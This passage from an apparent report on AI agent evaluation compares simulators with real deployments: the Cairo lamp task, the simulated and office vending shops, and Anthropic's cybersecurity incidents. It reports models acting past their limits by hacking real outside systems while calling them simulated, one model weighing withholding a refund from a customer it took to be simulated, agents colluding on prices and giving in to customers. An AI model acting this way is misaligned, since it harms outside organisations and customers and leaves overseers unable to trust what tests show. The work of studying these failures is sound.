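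Public conversations may still be good enough for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour in 15 models' replies to WildChat messages, and compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri. Of the 55 pairs among the 11 models in both rankings, 53 were in the same order, even though one test used everyday conversations and the other used invented dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both rankings may reflect common faults, such as giving in to users or making things up. The agreement would then be little evidence about rare and serious failures.

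### New uses and rare events

Old conversations contain only what people asked of old models. If a new model can make purchases for the first time, no earlier conversation will show a model buying the wrong thing. People also give longer and riskier tasks to a model they find more capable. Replay stops after one reply, so it can miss misbehaviour that develops over several exchanges. But in early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from continuing the conversations, which also requires a simulated user and so adds the errors described earlier.

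A random sample will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, but a targeted sample might include it. Suppose the failure occurs only when a user asks the model to change security settings, and one conversation in 1,000 includes such a request. The failure then occurs in one in 10,000 conversations with that request, so replaying 100,000 of them would produce about ten failures. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the rate for all conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach, called *stratified sampling*, for future versions. It works only if the developer can guess which conversations are dangerous.

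Developers still need invented scenarios where they have no suitable conversations to replay, as with a new tool, a new kind of attack or an emergency that has never happened. For a familiar situation, they can forecast how often misbehaviour will occur by multiplying the rate at which the situation arose in past conversations by the rate of misbehaviour in the invented scenario. For a new tool, they can't measure the first rate until people start using it.

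## Cases where simulation and reality came apart

Testers can also build a simulator from the record of a real failure and check whether the failure happens again. Ahmed and Khalil's simulator, Memphis, began this way.

### Two lamps in Cairo

In October 2026, Ahmed and Khalil gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds and had it direct two workers in Cairo over chat. It had five afternoon shifts to get as many USB desk lamps built as it could, and the workers finished two.

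The lamp design was sound. It used a small LED module, which a technician wired for 50 pounds, on a folding phone stand that cost 180. But the shop had five of these stands and the model bought only one. It then paid 600 pounds to have six more lights wired on the other side of the city, plus 865 pounds for car rides, and had almost nothing to mount them on. The second lamp stood on a piece of card. Also, in 12 of 19 cases, a Cairo shop could not meet a worker's first request for an item, because it was out of stock, sold a different type or did not have enough. But Ahmed and Khalil think the model's own decisions reduced the number of lamps more than these setbacks did.

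Memphis simulates the first two shifts. Another copy of GPT-6.1 Sol plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city, and it gets its information in three ways:

- Facts that the workers observed are the same in every run. The phone-accessory shop always has five folding stands, for example.
- Facts that nobody observed, such as other shops' stock or how many lights a technician can wire in a day, come from ranges of plausible values. Ahmed and Khalil draw them again for each simulated version of the city, which is a form of domain randomization.
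- Setbacks happen at the rates counted in the real chats. A separate program decides at random when a worker makes a mistake and what kind it is, because the model playing the workers chose only minor ones, such as late reports.

Earlier versions show why these rules were necessary. In one run, the simulated workers could not find the delivery address without the internet, so 14 finished lamps never arrived. In another run, they found it easily. One version was also too easy. An agent met its target of five lamps using card tubes with light strips taped inside, and every lamp worked even though the agent had not tested the design.

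The table shows the average number of lamps delivered in the final version. The hint is a one-page note on where to buy parts and who can wire them.

| Agent | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

The 9.2 figure shows that the task is possible, at least in the simulator. The 1.0 figure can't be compared directly with the two real lamps, because those took five shifts. After two real shifts, the model had a design but hadn't produced a lamp yet.

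Without the hint, GPT-6.1 Sol often repeated in simulation the mistakes it had made in reality. Ahmed and Khalil counted 9 of 15 runs, across three versions of the simulator, in which it turned down stands, bought too few or improvised them. Some of this resemblance comes from the simulator's design. Stands are scarce in Memphis because they were scarce in Cairo, and Ahmed and Khalil knew how the model had failed when they designed the simulator.

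### Which errors they could check

Ahmed and Khalil could check whether the simulator kept to its recorded facts. Claude Opus 5.5 read the full record of each run and looked for errors that might have changed the number of lamps. In the ten final runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude found one error that plausibly changed the number: a simulated technician refused three times to take on more work, although the recorded facts allowed it.

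For six of eight kinds of setback, the simulated and real rates agreed within their margins of error. But long car rides ran late in all 44 simulated cases, compared with four of six real ones, and a worker's first request for an item failed 83% of the time in simulation, compared with 63% in reality.

This comparison exposed a mistake in the file of facts that reading the runs could not. The file made only one technician across the city unreliable. Real technicians missed the promised time in three of five cases, while the simulated ones who wired the lights kept all 20 of their promises. The reviewing model did not flag this because each simulated technician was doing what the file specified. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that if the file were corrected, the runs with the hint would lose between 0.04 and 2.3 lamps each, depending on how long the delays last.

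There was no way to check the parts of the city that nobody had seen. In the final runs without the hint, about a third of GPT-6.1 Sol's log entries that named a business included at least one that the workers had never dealt with. The simulated workers also can't discover a shop that is missing from the file, however long they search, so persistence may be less useful in the simulation than in Cairo. Such errors still count towards the simulation lemma's bound.

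Ahmed and Khalil had already built a different simulator, which relied mainly on hand-written rules. In 14 of its 16 reviewed runs, GPT-6.1 Sol failed because of improvised stands. The agreement between the simulators suggests that the failure comes from the agent rather than from quirks of one program, though both used GPT models and drew on the same real attempt. A second simulator that made every technician late as often as the real ones would probably have exposed the mistake about wiring times, but it would not have revealed a street of shops that no worker had visited.

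It is less likely that two simulators would have predicted the shortage of stands before anyone checked the shops. Their developers would have had to guess what the shops stocked, and the taped tubes of card suggest that a language model filling such gaps makes the simulated world easier than the real one.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulated a vending machine business before trying a real one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' emails, using information about real wholesalers. A formula determined how much customers bought. A product's sales fell as its price rose, and also depended on the weekday, the season, the weather, the variety of products and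 chance.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. One person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes what happened when a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It lost money. The table compares its failures with those in the simulation:

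| Kind of failure | Simulated shop | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on things that were not true | Tried to stock goods that had not arrived; tried to contact the FBI about the $2 fee after "closing" the business | Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist; claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer |
| Neglecting the business | Stopped ordering and selling | Ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 |
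| Giving in to customers | Could not happen | Gave discounts and free goods when asked; sold metal cubes below cost |

Backlund and Petersson's simulation gave fair warning of the first kind of failure. An agent that had lost track of its situation in simulation might well do so in an office, though nobody could have predicted the detail of the blazer. The simulation gave no warning of the last kind because it represented customers with a formula, which couldn't ask for a discount or argue about a price. Running it more times would not have changed that.

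The weakness appeared in more than one model. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines and six language models, none of which made a meaningful profit. The agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

However, these shops probably make the problem look worse than it is, because most were in the offices of AI companies, where staff, unlike ordinary customers, tried to trick the agents several times a day. The real shop in Project Vend was also partly simulated, since Andon Labs played the wholesaler and the agent's emails never left the experiment.

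A simulator that used language models as customers would plausibly have caught this failure, because they can ask for a discount, repeat the request and invent a reason for it. Simulated customers tend to be too polite, so the testers would probably have had to tell some of them to haggle or cheat. A second formula with different assumptions about prices and weather would not have helped, because its customers would not have spoken either.

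Andon Labs has since added some of this to the simulation. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI test results, Vending-Bench 2 includes adversarial suppliers and delays and builds on lessons from real deployments.

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how newer models, better tools and stricter procedures made the shop more profitable. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that the two agents had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. Staff also found new ways to trick the agents. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date, which US law has banned since 1958, until an employee pointed out the ban.

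Simulation can also reveal failures in how an agent treats competitors, which the office shop couldn't do because it had none. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which three newer models ran rival machines and could email one another. The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. By June 2026, the real experiment had expanded to AI-run stores and cafes, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

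### Reality taken for a test

Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated shop where Anthropic's Fable model considered withholding a customer's refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. The model reasoned this way because of evaluation awareness, meaning it recognized that it was being tested, and it was right that the shop was simulated. In several cybersecurity tests, models reasoned the same way about real systems.

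The instructions for these tests told Claude models that they were in an exercise without internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models reached real systems belonging to outside organisations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four such incidents and what each model believed:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.
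- An unreleased research model ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it later recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target.
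- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but it too assumed that the systems it found belonged to the exercise. Its task had become impossible, and it had tried to give up, but the command for doing so did not work.

Only two of the four models therefore mistook reality for a simulation. The other two mistook the limits of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task.

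The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, however, the model clearly treated what it saw as real after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. When researchers interrupted copies of the run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, it often admitted that they might at early points in the run, but rarely at later ones.

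Mythos 5's mistaken belief about its surroundings only partly explained its behavior, because changing what it believed did not reliably change what it did. When Anthropic added stronger signs at one point in the record that the surroundings were real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued with its original plan about as often as before. It abandoned that plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

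Training may have encouraged the model's belief that it was in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may tend to conclude that it is in one. Anthropic found cases in training where Mythos 5 excused reckless behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation, which was true in those cases. Such cases were rare and became rarer as training went on, and Anthropic did not identify a single root cause.

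Meta had a similar incident with its Muse Spark model. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular, the outside company that ran the test, called it "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" as in Anthropic's incidents. Meta promised a full account but had not yet explained what its model believed. The two developers' tests shared the faulty setup, so, like climate models that share code, they were not independent checks on each other.

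A different simulated exercise would probably have revealed the recklessness. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably too high for ordinary conditions, because the program that runs the exercise is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

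The new exercise still can't reproduce a model's mistaken belief that a real situation is fake. In every run where a model did serious harm, it had reasoned, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Adding more simulators would not help, since a model that believed it was in a simulator would be right in all of them. Testers can make a simulation look more real, but they can't learn from simulation alone how often a model will dismiss genuine signs that a situation is real.

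### A driverless car after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise gave this account in a recall report that November to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The company changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still in a similar situation.

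Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, but any virtual tests Cruise had run had not led it to correct how the car responded when a person was on the ground. A second simulator with different physics or better images would probably have missed the problem too if it ran the same scenarios. A test that ends at the moment of impact can't show what the car does next. To find this failure, testers would have needed to simulate one collision that leads to another, keep the injured person in the scene and continue the run. Adding more simulators that test lane-keeping on an empty road would not have exposed the problem, but one built to study what happens after crashes might have.

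### Why one case cannot give a rate

If a failure has happened even once in reality and a simulator can't produce it, the simulator's coverage is incomplete, however many of its runs succeed. In the office shop, one customer asking for a discount was enough to reveal such a gap.

A failure rate can't be estimated without knowing how many times the failure could have happened, and for most cases nobody has that count. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. In August it found a fourth incident, a single run, among records that the first search had missed. It then searched 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, which makes seven runs in total, or about one per 69 million records. A developer needs to know how often a model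 keeps going when the connection is open and the task can't be solved as intended, and neither figure measures that.

A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain, even when the number of occasions is known exactly. Under the usual assumption that rare events occur independently, a single observed case is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 at 95% confidence, a range of about 220-fold. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range. In Memphis, the technicians missed three of five promises, so their true rate of lateness was between 27% and 85%, at 90% confidence. Ahmed and Khalil calculate that estimating this rate to within ten percentage points would take about 65 cases, or 13 projects like the one in Cairo.

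Well-documented cases are also a biased sample, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and wrote up. People investigate failures but record little about the many uneventful days in similar conditions, so a collection of these cases can't show which failures are common.

Petersson describes how to learn more from a single incident by repeating it many times in simulation. Andon Labs also runs radio stations with AI hosts, and a Gemini host once played a song strongly associated with Nazi marches when a listener requested it. The company copied the station as it stood, including the agent's history, and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, although 25 refusals in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

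The copied agents seem less likely to suspect a simulation, especially in the first few turns, because they start with a real history. But these figures measure only how often a model plays the song after someone requests it. Andon Labs can learn how often listeners make such requests only by keeping real stations on the air.
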